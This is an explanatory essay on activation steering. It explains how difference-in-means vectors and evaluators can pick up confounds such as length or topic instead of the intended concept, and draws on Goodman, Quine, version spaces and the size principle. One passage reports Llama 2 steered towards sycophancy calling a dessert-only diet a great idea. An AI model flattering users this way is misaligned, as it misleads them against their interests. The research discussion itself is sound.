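# Why a few examples do not fix a target concept: what a steering vector learns and what an evaluator measures

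## What does it mean to define a target by examples?

Activation steering changes what a large language model writes without retraining it. While the model generates text, a program adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the model's internal state. This shifts the output towards some property, such as a more cheerful tone or a greater tendency to agree with the user. The vector usually comes from examples. A researcher collects texts that have the property and texts that lack it, runs both sets through the model, and subtracts the average internal state for the second set from the average for the first.

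Often the researcher can also name the property. Anyone who knows the word "sycophancy", for instance, can check whether the examples illustrate undue agreement with the user. A tone of voice is harder to put into words. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, steered models towards an author's style, given only a sample of that author's earlier writing. They argue that a verbal description would flatten the fine-grained patterns that make an author recognisable. Such samples tend to be small. Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, had seven training texts per author, and Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, tested measures of style on less than 1,500 words of reference text. Someone who wants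 an assistant to write in her own voice can likewise point to a few texts and ask for more like these, but that doesn't specify in what respect the new texts should be like them.

The exemplars are the texts she points to, and the contrast examples are texts she sets against them as not showing the target. The intended concept is what she wants more of when she chooses the exemplars. It is in her head, and the texts are the only information about it that goes into the steering vector or any automatic score.

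### The boat notes

Suppose a woman wants to define understatement by examples. She has six notes from a friend who keeps a boat, including "Hit the pier. The pier is fine." and "Some water in the cabin. Moved the biscuits." All six are understated, short and about boats. For contrast, she takes six long, effusive texts on other subjects, such as a three-page rave about a wedding cake and a breathless account of a football final. Her examples of understatement are about boats only because those were the notes she had. Their shortness is also incidental, though she might have to think before deciding that a long understated letter would suit her too.

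She makes a steering vector from the twelve texts. She also uses them to build an evaluator to score the steered output, because they are her only record of what she wants.

### From examples to a steering vector

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which is often several thousand numbers long. Steering rests on the assumption that many properties of text correspond to directions in the space of these lists, so that pushing the activations along a direction gives the output more of that property. The assumption holds better for some properties than for others.

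The most established way to find a direction, according to *Selective Steering* (2026), is the difference in means. Write $E$ for the set of exemplars, $C$ for the set of contrast examples, and $a_\ell(x)$ for the activation that text $x$ produces at layer $\ell$. The steering vector is the average over the exemplars minus the average over the contrast examples:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x \in E} a_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C} a_\ell(x)$$

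For the boat notes this is an average of six lists of numbers minus an average of six others. While the model writes, a program then replaces the activation $h_\ell$ at the chosen layer with

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\, v_\ell$$

where the multiplier $\alpha$ sets the strength. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) applies this second formula to a user's writing style. A negative multiplier pushes the other way.

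A text has many tokens, and the formula does not specify which activation should represent the whole text. Tran and colleagues average over all the tokens of a text. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) take one average over the tokens of all the positive texts and another over those of all the negative texts, so longer texts get more weight. With the boat notes, this would make the rave about the wedding cake count for more than a shorter contrast example.

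Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used much more orderly examples. Each pair contained the same multiple-choice question twice, followed once by the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour and once by the letter of the answer that showed its opposite. They took the difference between the activations at the two letters, averaged it over many pairs, and added the result at every token after the user's prompt. When a user proposed eating nothing but dessert, Llama 2 called it a great idea with the sycophancy vector added and declined to recommend it with the vector subtracted. Larger multipliers on the vector made the text worse, so they kept to a limited range.

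Both members of a pair contain the same question, so subtracting one from the other should largely cancel the question's topic, length and wording, leaving mostly the behaviour. But in the boat notes, every exemplar is about boats and no contrast example is, so nothing about boats cancels.

Suppose, as a toy example, that an activation had only three numbers, the first rising with understatement, the second with shortness and the third with boats. If the exemplars average $(1, 3, 2)$ and the contrast examples average $(0, 0, 0)$, the steering vector is the difference, $(1, 3, 2)$. It contains all three properties, in proportions that depend on how strongly the model's activations register each one and not on what the woman wants. Shortness is the largest part and may well be what changes most when the model writes. Real activations have no labelled slots like these, so the mixture is harder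 to notice.

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such a mixture. For each of ten concepts, they built two training sets of equal size: a balanced set with a natural spread of topics, and a lopsided set with about 90% of its examples from a single topic cluster. The vector from the lopsided set had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the direction of that topic, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Its steering score was 0.306, compared with 0.565 for the vector from the balanced set. Removing the topic component from the lopsided set's vector raised its score to 0.583, so that component probably caused the low score. They subtracted the mean of all their concept classes, whereas the formula above subtracts the mean of one contrast set, so the exact figures may not carry over to the plain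 difference in means.

The steered concept is the property that the steering vector increases in the model's outputs, regardless of the vector's label or what was used to make it. It can match the intended concept, but the procedure does not guarantee this. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested 40 datasets in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* and concluded that in many cases the vector may not correspond to the concept the researcher had in mind.

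Six examples is also very few. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that vectors for the same behaviour varied widely between random draws of only 5 to 30 training examples, but were almost identical between draws of 200 to 500. More notes would therefore give the woman a steadier vector, but if all the notes were about boats, the vector would still represent boats as well.

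### How an evaluator scores the output

To find out whether steering worked, she needs an evaluator, meaning whatever scores outputs for the target. Three kinds are common.

A classifier learns from labelled texts to tell the exemplars from the contrast examples, then labels or scores any new text. In *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026), for instance, a linear classifier learns to tell Proust, Céline and Yourcenar apart by the frequencies of short character sequences, then attributes each of the language models' imitations to one of the three.

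A similarity score compares the embedding of the output with that of the examples. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a whole text, so that texts the network treats as alike have embeddings that are close together. The score is typically the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings.

A judge model is a language model that receives the exemplars in its prompt and is asked whether a text belongs with them. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o five texts by an author and asked which of two candidates was closer to them in style. Panickssery and colleagues, by contrast, told GPT-4 which behaviour to look for and had it rate answers from 1 to 10. A judge model given only exemplars has to work out the target from the texts.

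People can also score outputs, as they did in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), which tested steering towards styles such as joy. Raters already know what the word "joy" means. A rater given only six boat notes would have to guess the target, much as a judge model does.

The measured concept is the property to which the evaluator's score responds. It too can differ from the score's name. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, explain how this can happen with embeddings meant to capture style. Many such embeddings come from training a network to recognise whether two texts have the same author. Because authors tend to return to the same subjects, the network can succeed partly by encoding subject matter. Almost any nautical text could then score high on "style" similarity to the boat notes. Copying can also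 raise a score. Tran and colleagues found that a plain instruction to imitate the author produced very high similarity scores, but they set those scores aside because the outputs reused so much of the exemplar's wording.

Judge models can have the same problem. On news articles, Cho and colleagues' judge picked the right author 90.1% of the time. Accuracy fell to 80.5% when the wrong candidate was the article by another author with the most similar vocabulary. The judge had probably relied partly on topic, although matching on vocabulary may also have reduced some stylistic differences in word choice. For the ten authors the judge recognised most reliably, accuracy fell only from 98.1% to 96.8%, so the judge was not relying on topic alone.

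### A vector for "short" and an evaluator for "about boats"

Suppose the woman's steering vector makes text shorter and her evaluator gives higher scores to texts about boats. Both fit the examples she supplied. Every exemplar is short and every contrast example is long, so "short" sorts the twelve texts exactly as she did. "About boats" and "understated" sort them the same way. Which of these concepts a learner ends up with depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever leads it to one fitting concept rather than another. The vector and the evaluator come from different procedures, and often from different models, so there is no particular reason to expect them to reflect the same concept.

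The disagreement appears only with other texts:

| Text | Understated (intended) | Short (steered) | About boats (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the six exemplars | yes | yes | yes |
| Each of the six contrast examples | no | no | no |
| "Boiler exploded! Total catastrophe! Come at once!" | no | yes | no |
| An ecstatic two-page report on a regatta | no | no | yes |
| A long, calm letter that mentions near the end that the boiler is now in the garden | yes | no | no |

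Her steered model might write something like the message about the boiler when she asks for a note to her landlord. The regatta report would get a high score from her evaluator. She wanted the calm letter, but in this case the vector does not steer the model towards it and the evaluator gives it a low score.

Actual vectors and evaluators rarely track a single concept. Hiramatsu and colleagues describe difference-in-means vectors as entangling several concepts of meaning and style in one direction, and a real evaluator may well respond a little to tone and length and a good deal to subject. The single-concept case is easier to follow, but the same problem arises when the vector and the evaluator each track a mixture of concepts and the mixtures differ.

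The last three texts in the table are out-of-distribution, which means they are unlike the examples from which she made the vector and the evaluator. The term is always relative to a particular set of examples. Tan and colleagues used it for a change of prompt. They made vectors under one kind of prompt, applied them under another, and found that the vectors often carried over reasonably well but on average steered less effectively than in the original setting. For the boat notes, a change of subject is enough to make a text out-of-distribution, and so is a new combination of familiar features. The regatta report has the subject of the exemplars and the length and gush of the contrast examples, a combination found in none of the twelve texts. Most of what the woman will ask her assistant to write is out-of-distribution in one of these ways. Another note from the friend about the boat would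 not be, and all three concepts would probably still agree on it.

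## Why can a handful of examples not settle which concept is meant?

An example can only rule out concepts that sort it wrongly, so even a hundred more notes like the first six would not show whether the woman means "understated", "short" or "about boats". As long as there are texts she hasn't labelled, more than one concept will sort all the labelled ones correctly, and choosing between those concepts requires something besides the examples.

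### Grue and gavagai

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known form of this argument in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, using the invented colour word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and somebody observes it before a chosen future date, say 1 January 2036, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and each is also grue because somebody examined it before 2036. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two claims conflict over an emerald first dug up in 2037, which should be green under the first claim and blue under the second.

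Nobody expects the blue one, and Goodman asked what justifies that when the observations are the same for both claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the paradox indicates that we must distinguish projectible from non-projectible predicates before we can learn by induction. A predicate is projectible if we may carry it over from cases we have seen to cases we haven't.

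Concepts as odd as grue also fit the boat notes. One is "understated if under a hundred words, rhymed if longer". The six notes qualify because they are understated and under a hundred words. The six contrast examples, including the rave about the wedding cake, fail because they are longer and don't rhyme. The concept therefore sorts all twelve texts correctly, but it rejects the calm letter about the boiler and accepts a gushing, rhymed ode in forty stanzas.

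Goodman argued that whether a concept such as grue is contrived depends on which words one starts with. In English, the definition of "grue" has two cases and mentions a date, while "green" is a basic colour word. But let "bleen" apply to blue things observed before 2036 and to green things not observed before then. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to define "green" as "grue if first observed before 2036, and bleen otherwise", so they would consider green the contrived concept.

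In *Word and Object*, the philosopher Quine (1960) identified an ambiguity that no further observation would clear up. He imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language, who say "Gavagai" when a rabbit is in view. The linguist can translate the whole utterance as "There's a rabbit", but the term "gavagai" still might not refer to rabbits. It might apply to brief stages in a rabbit's life, or to undetached parts of rabbits. It might name the single scattered thing made up of all the rabbits in the world, or the universal, rabbithood. Pointing won't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a rabbit stage, a rabbit part and all the rest.

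The linguist can't ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, or whether there are two gavagais here or one, until he knows which expressions in the language mean "same" and "two". Quine argued that the linguist could keep any of the translations of "gavagai" by adjusting his translations of those expressions to match. Philosophers dispute whether this always works. *Gavagai again* (Williams, 2008) lists attempts by Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor to find counterexamples, and later patches to the argument.

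Someone who only wants an assistant to write in a certain way can ignore rival concepts that agree on every possible text, since the assistant would write the same way whichever it followed. The ambiguity of pointing matters more to her, because each boat note is understated, short and about boats, and could be an example of any of these. In practice, when the linguist decides that "gavagai" means a whole rabbit, he relies on an assumption that is probably right but that he didn't learn from the rabbits, namely that the speakers are enough like him to have a short word for rabbits and none for rabbit stages.

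### Entrenchment, simplicity and natural kinds

Goodman's answer to grue was entrenchment. People have used "green" successfully in many past predictions and "grue" in hardly any, so "green" is the predicate to project. This is a fairly good description of what people do. It also rules out "understated if under a hundred words, rhymed if longer", which has no history of use. But "short", "about boats" and "understated" all have long histories of use, and nothing in those histories favours one of them as the concept the six notes are meant to illustrate. Entrenchment helps even less with a tone that nobody has named, such as the particular manner of one friend.

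Another answer is to choose the simplest concept that fits, but Goodman's point about vocabulary applies here too, because "green" is simple in one language and complicated in another. Richard Swinburne proposed to project the predicate that one can check without knowing the time or place. A person can tell that a stone is green by looking at it, but to tell whether it is grue she also needs to know the date. This test rules out grue but not the concept about rhyme, which anyone can check from the text alone, and it doesn't help to choose between "short" and "understated".

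Quine later took up Goodman's problem and connected projectible predicates with natural kinds, groups whose members resemble one another in the relevant way. Green emeralds form a kind, unlike grue emeralds. He couldn't define either "kind" or "similarity" without relying on the other. He suggested that people are born with much of their sense of similarity, and that natural selection has favoured the versions that led to successful predictions. On this account, teaching by pointing works as well as it does because the learner's sense of similarity is close to the teacher's.

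This helps the woman more if she shows the notes to a neighbour than if she gives them to a language model or a classifier, whose measure of similarity comes from its training and may not be close to hers. Even a neighbour would see several real resemblances among the notes. The three replies are most convincing against rival concepts that no one would seriously propose, but her problem is with rivals that a sensible person might well believe she meant.

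### Counting the concepts that fit

Computer science has a version of the same problem in which the rival concepts can be counted. A hypothesis class is the set of concepts that a learner can consider. The version space is the subset that fits every example seen so far. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, described a method guaranteed to find all the rules consistent with a set of positive and negative examples. Each new example eliminates the candidates that conflict with it. Mitchell discussed the method in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy.

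To count anything, one has to say what a concept is. Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026), in *What Makes a Gavagai?*, use a definition that suits the boat notes, although their own interest is in whether models can learn concepts from images. A concept $h$ is a nonempty set of required attributes. An item $x$ has some set of attributes $V(x)$, and it belongs to the concept if it has all the required ones, that is, if $h \subseteq V(x)$. They start from a single exemplar. With a set $E$ of exemplars and a set $C$ of contrast examples, the version space is

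$$\mathcal{H} = \{\, h \neq \emptyset : h \subseteq V(x) \text{ for all } x \in E, \;\; h \nsubseteq V(x) \text{ for all } x \in C \,\}$$

Suppose only three attributes of a text could matter: being understated, being short and being about boats. The target concept could require any one of these, any two, or all three, which gives seven possibilities. Every boat note has all three attributes and every contrast example has none, so all seven possibilities fit the twelve texts. A single boat note would have left the same seven, so the other eleven texts do not narrow the choice.

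Now she adds a better contrast example: "Mast down! Sail in ribbons! Worst day of my life!" It is short and about boats but not understated, so it rules out "short", "about boats" and "short and about boats", which would all include it. The four remaining candidates all require understatement. One also requires the text to be short, one requires it to be about boats, and one requires both. The new example can't rule out these extra requirements because it is short and about boats.

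The calm letter about the boiler can settle which concept is meant, because it is understated but long and not about boats. If she adds it as an exemplar, neither shortness nor boats can be a requirement, which leaves only "understated". The letter would have done this without the message about the mast. It is a disambiguating example, an input that distinguishes between concepts that agree on all the existing exemplars.

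That result depends on what counts as a concept. Suppose the learner can consider any yes/no rule. Three attributes, each present or absent, make eight combinations, and a rule assigns yes or no to each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules. The boat notes fix the answer for one combination and the original contrast examples fix it for another, which leaves $2^6 = 64$ rules. The calm letter and the message about the mast fix two more, which leaves 16.

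| Examples | Candidates if a concept is a set of required attributes | Candidates if any yes/no rule is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One boat note | 7 | 128 |
| The original twelve texts | 7 | 64 |
| The twelve and the message about the mast | 4 | 32 |
| The twelve and the calm letter | 1 | 32 |
| The twelve and both additions | 1 | 16 |

The 16 rules also don't help to classify a combination she hasn't labelled. For example, eight of them accept a short, understated text on another subject and eight reject it. However many combinations she labels, the rules that still fit her labels split evenly on each one she hasn't. A learner that treats these rules as equally good can reproduce her labels but can only guess on anything new. To generalise, it needs a narrower class of rules or a preference among them.

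Real texts also have far more than three attributes. The friend wrote all six notes, perhaps in the past tense and without adjectives. If the exemplars share ten attributes that every contrast example lacks, 1,023 sets of requirements fit, and the number of yes/no rules that fit has 308 digits. The calm letter still rules out every attribute it lacks as a requirement, but if the same friend wrote it, "understated", "written by this friend" and the combination of the two all remain possible.

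A narrow class therefore needs fewer examples, but it may not contain the intended concept. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, warned that a learner with a fixed, poorly fitting language for concepts may be unable to describe the right concept, and so unable to learn it. Suppose the woman next rejects a short, understated note of condolence because it sounds cold. She wants understatement except about deaths, and no set of required attributes can express that. Only "understated" was left after the calm letter, and the condolence note eliminates it. The version space is now empty, although eight rules would still fit if the class were unrestricted.

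An empty version space at least shows that something is wrong. If a learner limited to required attributes had never seen the condolence note, she would have ended up with one candidate and no sign of a problem.

A learner can rank concepts instead of excluding them. The textbook chapter *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* contrasts the two approaches. If a learner considers only conjunctions, meaning lists of requirements, its bias comes from the limited set of rules it can consider. A decision tree, which classifies an item by a series of questions, can represent any yes/no rule, so its bias comes from preferring smaller trees. This is the appeal to simplicity again. On the original twelve texts about boats, three trees with a single question fit perfectly: "Is it understated?", "Is it short?" and "Is it about boats?" They are equally small, so simplicity can't choose among them.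 Once she adds the message about the mast, only the question about understatement still fits, and a preference for small trees would choose it from among the 32 remaining rules.

### The size principle

People are often confident about a concept after seeing only three or four examples of it and none of what falls outside it. The psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum used a guessing game to study how they do this in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*. Eight people saw one or more numbers between 1 and 100 that a computer program had accepted, then rated how likely the program was to accept each of 30 other numbers.

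After the single example 16, most numbers got fairly similar ratings, though numbers that seem more like 16, such as 8 or 17, got somewhat higher ones. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, almost all the ratings were close to 0 or 1, depending on whether the number was a power of two. Yet "even numbers" and "all numbers under 80" also fit those four examples.

Tenenbaum explained the jump with Bayes' rule. The learner starts with a prior probability $p(h)$ for each concept $h$, which expresses how plausible it is before any examples. The learner then multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of seeing these examples if $h$ were the right concept. If the program picks its examples at random from the numbers it accepts, the likelihood of $n$ examples $X$ is

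$$p(X \mid h) = \frac{1}{|h|^n}$$

when all of them belong to $h$, and zero otherwise. Here $|h|$ is the number of items in the concept. Smaller concepts get a higher likelihood, and their advantage grows exponentially with each further example. This is the size principle.

There are 50 even numbers from 1 to 100 and six powers of two, leaving out the number 1. A random draw from the powers of two produces a 16 one time in six, and a random draw from the even numbers one time in fifty. For one example the ratio is about 8 to 1. For four it is

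$$\left(\frac{50}{6}\right)^4 \approx 4{,}800$$

to 1 in favour of "powers of two", before priors. (Counting 1 as a power of two brings this down to about 2,600 to 1.) Someone who had thought "even numbers" ten times as plausible beforehand would still end up favouring "powers of two" by about 480 to 1. The intuition is that if the program accepted all even numbers, it would be a strange coincidence for the first four to be powers of two.

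To predict whether the program will accept a new number, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the concepts that contain it. The predictions are close to yes or no when one concept has nearly all the probability, and fall off gradually when many similar concepts share it. People's ratings also fell off gradually after examples such as 16, 23, 19 and 20. The full model matched the ratings well, with an $R^2$ of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The $R^2$ was 0.74 for a version without the size principle, and 0.47 for a version that kept the size principle but used only the smallest concept.

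The size principle doesn't rule out grue-like concepts, however. One rival that Tenenbaum mentions is "all powers of two, except 32 or 4". It contains exactly the four numbers in the examples, so the size principle favors it over "powers of two" by $(6/4)^4$, or about 5 to 1. The model excludes this rival only because its hypothesis class is limited to 5,083 concepts, made up of familiar mathematical properties and unbroken ranges of numbers. The restriction is reasonable, since people don't think of such concepts either, but it comes from what psychologists know about people and not from the four examples.

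The argument also assumes that the examples are random draws from the concept. Suppose instead that a player chooses the numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64 herself and asks the program about each, and it accepts all four. A program that accepts even numbers would accept all four, and so would one that accepts powers of two. Both concepts therefore have a likelihood of 1, and only the priors can separate them. The numbers and the answers are the same as before, but they no longer favour the smaller concept, because the player's choice explains why all four are powers of two.

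People are only partly sensitive to this difference. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) found that people followed the size principle more often when the task made explicit that the examples were randomly sampled from the concept, but still not consistently.

For the boat notes, the size principle favours the wrong concept. The smallest of the seven candidates is the one with all three requirements, because fewer texts are understated, short and about boats than are merely understated. Suppose that one understated text in ten is about boats. Six notes would then favour "understated and about boats" over "understated" by $10^6$ to 1. This calculation assumes that she drew the notes at random from all understated texts. She took them from a friend who keeps a boat, so they would have been about boats whichever of the two concepts she had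 in mind. A learner that did not account for this would become more confident in the wrong concept with every note.

### Enough examples for the texts that matter

A learner may not need to single out one concept. Ogata and colleagues set a weaker goal, which they call sufficiency. A set of examples is sufficient for a set of queries if, for each query, all the concepts left in the version space assign the same label. The learner can then classify every query correctly without knowing which of these concepts is the right one, provided that the right one is among them.

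With required attributes as the hypothesis class, the original twelve texts are enough to classify another short, understated note about the boat, which all seven candidates accept, and another long rave about a cake, which all seven reject. They are not enough to classify the message to her landlord, or any other text with one or two of the three attributes. Adding the message about the mast leaves four candidates, all of which reject any text that isn't understated, including the ecstatic regatta report and the telegram about the exploding boiler. The four still give different results for understated texts that are long or on other subjects. This is enough if she only wants to screen out gush, but to recognise a good letter to her landlord she needs the calm letter as well.

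The linguist in the gavagai case may never find out whether the term refers to rabbits or to rabbit stages, but all the translations give the same predictions about when a speaker will assent to "Gavagai". His observations can therefore suffice to predict assent even if they never establish what the word refers to.

If a steering vector and an evaluator each tracked one of the surviving concepts, they would agree on every text for which her examples suffice, even if they had picked up different concepts. To know which texts those are, she would need a list of the concepts that each could have picked up. With three attributes, she can easily write out the list. If any yes/no rule is allowed, her examples suffice only for combinations she has already labelled. Nobody has such a list for a neural network, and the concepts it could pick up may include distinctions she has never thought of.

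Even when the candidates agree, they can be wrong. Once the calm letter is added, "understated" is the only candidate left, so by the definition her examples suffice for every text, including the condolence note. That note counts as understated, but she would not send it.

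## What does a steering vector take from its examples?

Adding the calm letter about the boiler to the woman's exemplars eliminates every set of required attributes except "understated", but it would barely change her steering vector. The vector is a difference in means, so it includes any attribute that is more common among the exemplars than among the contrast examples, and a seventh exemplar moves the exemplars' average only a seventh of the way towards itself.

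### The algebra of a difference in means

Assume that the attributes of a text add up in the model's activations. The activation for text $x$ is then

$$a(x) = b + \sum_k z_k(x)\, w_k\, u_k + e(x)$$

where $b$ is common to all texts and $e(x)$ is peculiar to this one. The number $z_k(x)$ is the degree to which the text has attribute $k$, from 0 to 1. The vector $u_k$ has length 1 and gives the direction in which the model represents the attribute. The weight $w_k$ is the strength of that representation, meaning how far the activation moves along $u_k$ as the attribute goes from absent to fully present. Subtracting the average over the contrast examples $C$ from the average over the exemplars $E$ gives

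$$v = \sum_k w_k\,\big(\bar z_k^{\,E} - \bar z_k^{\,C}\big)\, u_k \;+\; \big(\bar e^{\,E} - \bar e^{\,C}\big)$$

The common part $b$ cancels, and so does any attribute with the same average in both sets. Every other attribute stays in the vector. Its share depends on how much the two sets differ in it and on how strongly the model represents it ($w_k$). The woman can change that difference by choosing other texts, but she can't control $w_k$ and usually can't see it.

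The last term is chance. Even if an incidental attribute is equally common in the two kinds of text she draws from, the averages of six texts on each side will typically differ by about 0.58 standard deviations ($\sqrt{1/6 + 1/6}$). With 200 texts on each side, this falls to 0.1. Adding texts does not shrink the difference in boats in this way, because that difference comes from how she collected the notes.

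To see what the contrast examples do, suppose that the model represents understatement with strength 2, shortness with strength 5 and boats with strength 4, along three perpendicular directions. The six notes average 0.9 for understatement, 0.9 for shortness and 1 for boats. Her original contrast examples, the long raves on other subjects, average 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The differences are 0.8, 0.8 and 1, and multiplying each by its strength gives the vector $(2 \times 0.8,\; 5 \times 0.8,\; 4 \times 1) = (1.6,\; 4,\; 4)$. Its cosine similarity with the direction for understatement is only 0.27.

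Now she replaces the raves with six short, gushing messages about boats, like the one about the mast. Their averages are 0.1, 0.8 and 1, and they match the exemplars on topic and nearly match them on length. The new vector is $(1.6,\; 0.5,\; 0)$, and its cosine with understatement is 0.95. The table gives the vectors for these two sets and three others, all with the same exemplars.

| Contrast examples | Understatement | Shortness | Boats | Cosine with understatement |
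|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, effusive, other subjects (the original six) | 1.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.27 |
| Short, effusive, other subjects | 1.6 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.37 |
| Long, effusive, about boats | 1.6 | 4.0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Short, effusive, about boats | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Long, understated, other subjects | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

In the last row, the six understated notes produce a vector that contains no understatement, because the contrast examples are equally understated. The contrast examples therefore partly define the concept, even though the woman may think of them only as a neutral background. Matching only on length or only on topic helps little, because the attribute she left unmatched still dominates the vector.

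Matching shortens the vector from 5.9 to 1.7 but leaves its understatement component at 1.6, the same value in each of the first four rows. She would therefore need a larger multiplier to get the same total push, and more of that push would go towards understatement. If she scaled both vectors to a length of 6, the original would move the activation 1.6 units towards understatement and the matched one 5.7.

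The calm letter has a much smaller effect. It scores 0.9 for understatement, 0.1 for shortness and 0 for boats. Adding it to the six original exemplars changes the vector from $(1.6, 4, 4)$ to about $(1.6, 3.4, 3.4)$ and raises the cosine with understatement from 0.27 to 0.31. If she also adds the message about the mast to the original contrast examples, the cosine reaches 0.36. To raise it to 0.9 with exemplars alone, she would need 38 calm letters alongside the six notes, because shifting the average that far requires changing the balance of the whole set.

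Two of the simplifications make the example tidier than a real case. First, the directions in a real model are probably not at right angles. If understated texts in the training data tended to be short, the two directions might have a cosine of 0.3, and a push of one unit towards understatement would also move the activation 0.3 units towards shortness. No choice of contrast examples would prevent this. Second, the size of a component in the vector doesn't determine the size of its effect on the output, which depends on how the later layers process it. Quite different directions can have about the same effect.

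### Matched and unmatched examples in practice

Researchers who can name their concept often write the two sets of examples to match in everything else. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), for example, each pair of sentences differs only in its final word, as in "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Anything the sentences contribute about chefs should cancel within the pair. A language model supplied 100 such subjects for each concept.

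Poorly matched example pairs can make a steering vector change more than the intended concept. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes a vector meant to change the age of people in generated images. Some of the prompts used to build it paired a young woman with an old man, and the resulting vector changed gender as well as age. The remedy was to balance the pairs and use only the tokens relevant to the concept.

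The confounded attribute can also be the model's own answer. Suppose a researcher wants a direction for better reasoning about whether one sentence contradicts another. She compares activations from contradictory pairs that the model classified correctly with activations from those it got wrong. Every correct answer is "contradiction", and nearly every wrong answer is "entailment", the label for a sentence that follows from the other. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) points out that the difference between the two groups' mean activations should largely capture a preference for one label. Extracting the vector with principal component analysis instead didn't avoid the problem, and accuracy on entailment items fell to 44.2% with that vector.

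The woman can't use a template like the one about the chef, because she has no pair of words for her target. She could still match the examples by hand, but only on the attributes she has thought of. For instance, she could write a gushing version of each boat note at about the same length. This would remove boats and most of the length difference, but the vector would now contain the difference between the friend's writing and hers, because the friend wrote all the exemplars and she wrote all the contrast examples. If she asked a language model to write the gushing versions, the vector would contain the difference between the friend's prose and the model's.

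### Tests on forty datasets

The toy case shows how steering could go wrong. Tan and colleagues ran the first broad test of how often it does, on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Most of their 40 datasets consist of questions about a model's behaviour or persona, each with one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. They computed each vector as the difference in means at the position of the answer letter, then tested it on other questions from the same dataset.

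Their measure starts from the logits, the raw scores that a model assigns to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. For each question, they took

$$m_{LD} = \mathrm{Logit}(y_+) - \mathrm{Logit}(y_-)$$

where $y_+$ is the answer that shows the behaviour and $y_-$ is the other one. They measured this at seven multipliers from $-1.5$ to $1.5$ and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of the line is the steerability. If $m_{LD}$ rises steadily from $-1$ to $2$ as the multiplier goes from $-1$ to $1$, the steerability is 1.5. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour it is supposed to produce.

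The slopes differed greatly between datasets and between questions within a dataset. On several datasets, close to half of the questions had negative slopes. Some of these datasets had two separate clusters of questions, and the vector had the intended effect on one and the opposite effect on the other. The average slope over such a dataset can be near zero or mildly positive, which doesn't describe either cluster.

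Tan and colleagues suspected that these vectors encoded something other than the behaviour, so they examined the answer letters. They had already randomised whether A or B stood for the behaviour, which by the algebra above should cancel any difference between the letters, but steerability still depended on the letter. On a dataset about accepting changes to one's goals, the vector worked better when the behaviour's answer was B, and on one about a model's awareness of being a language model, it worked better when the answer was A. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", vectors generally worked better towards "Yes". These effects accounted for a large part of the variation on some datasets but left much of it unexplained on others.

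So balancing the examples doesn't fully solve the problem. The direction for a behaviour might overlap with the direction for a letter, as understatement might overlap with shortness. Or the later layers might respond differently to the same vector depending on which letter it has to make more likely. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, the woman could match her texts perfectly and still find that the vector works on some requests and not others, for reasons unrelated to tone.

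Datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues took this to mean that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. That fits the view that the examples matter a great deal, but each dataset also covers a different behaviour. If a dataset is hard to steer in both models, the correlation can't show whether its examples were badly chosen or its behaviour is hard to steer even with good examples.

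They also tested whether a vector survives a change of prompt. They added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the system message, which sets general rules for the conversation, or at the start of the user's message. To measure how well a vector $v_A$ from setting $A$ works in setting $B$, they compared it with a vector made in $B$ itself:

$$s_{\mathrm{rel}} = \frac{s(v_A, \mathcal{D}_B)}{s(v_B, \mathcal{D}_B)}$$

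Here $s$ is steerability and $\mathcal{D}_B$ is the dataset with the prompts of setting $B$. They call this ratio relative steerability. If the imported vector has a slope of 1.2 and the local one has a slope of 1.5, the ratio is 0.8.

Datasets that were easy to steer under the original prompts were mostly easy to steer under changed ones, with rank correlations of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. Transfer was somewhat worse when the unsteered model behaved differently in the two settings. The size of that difference had correlations of $-0.26$ and $-0.46$ with relative steerability. This is a problem because people usually want a steering vector for behaviour that the model doesn't already show.

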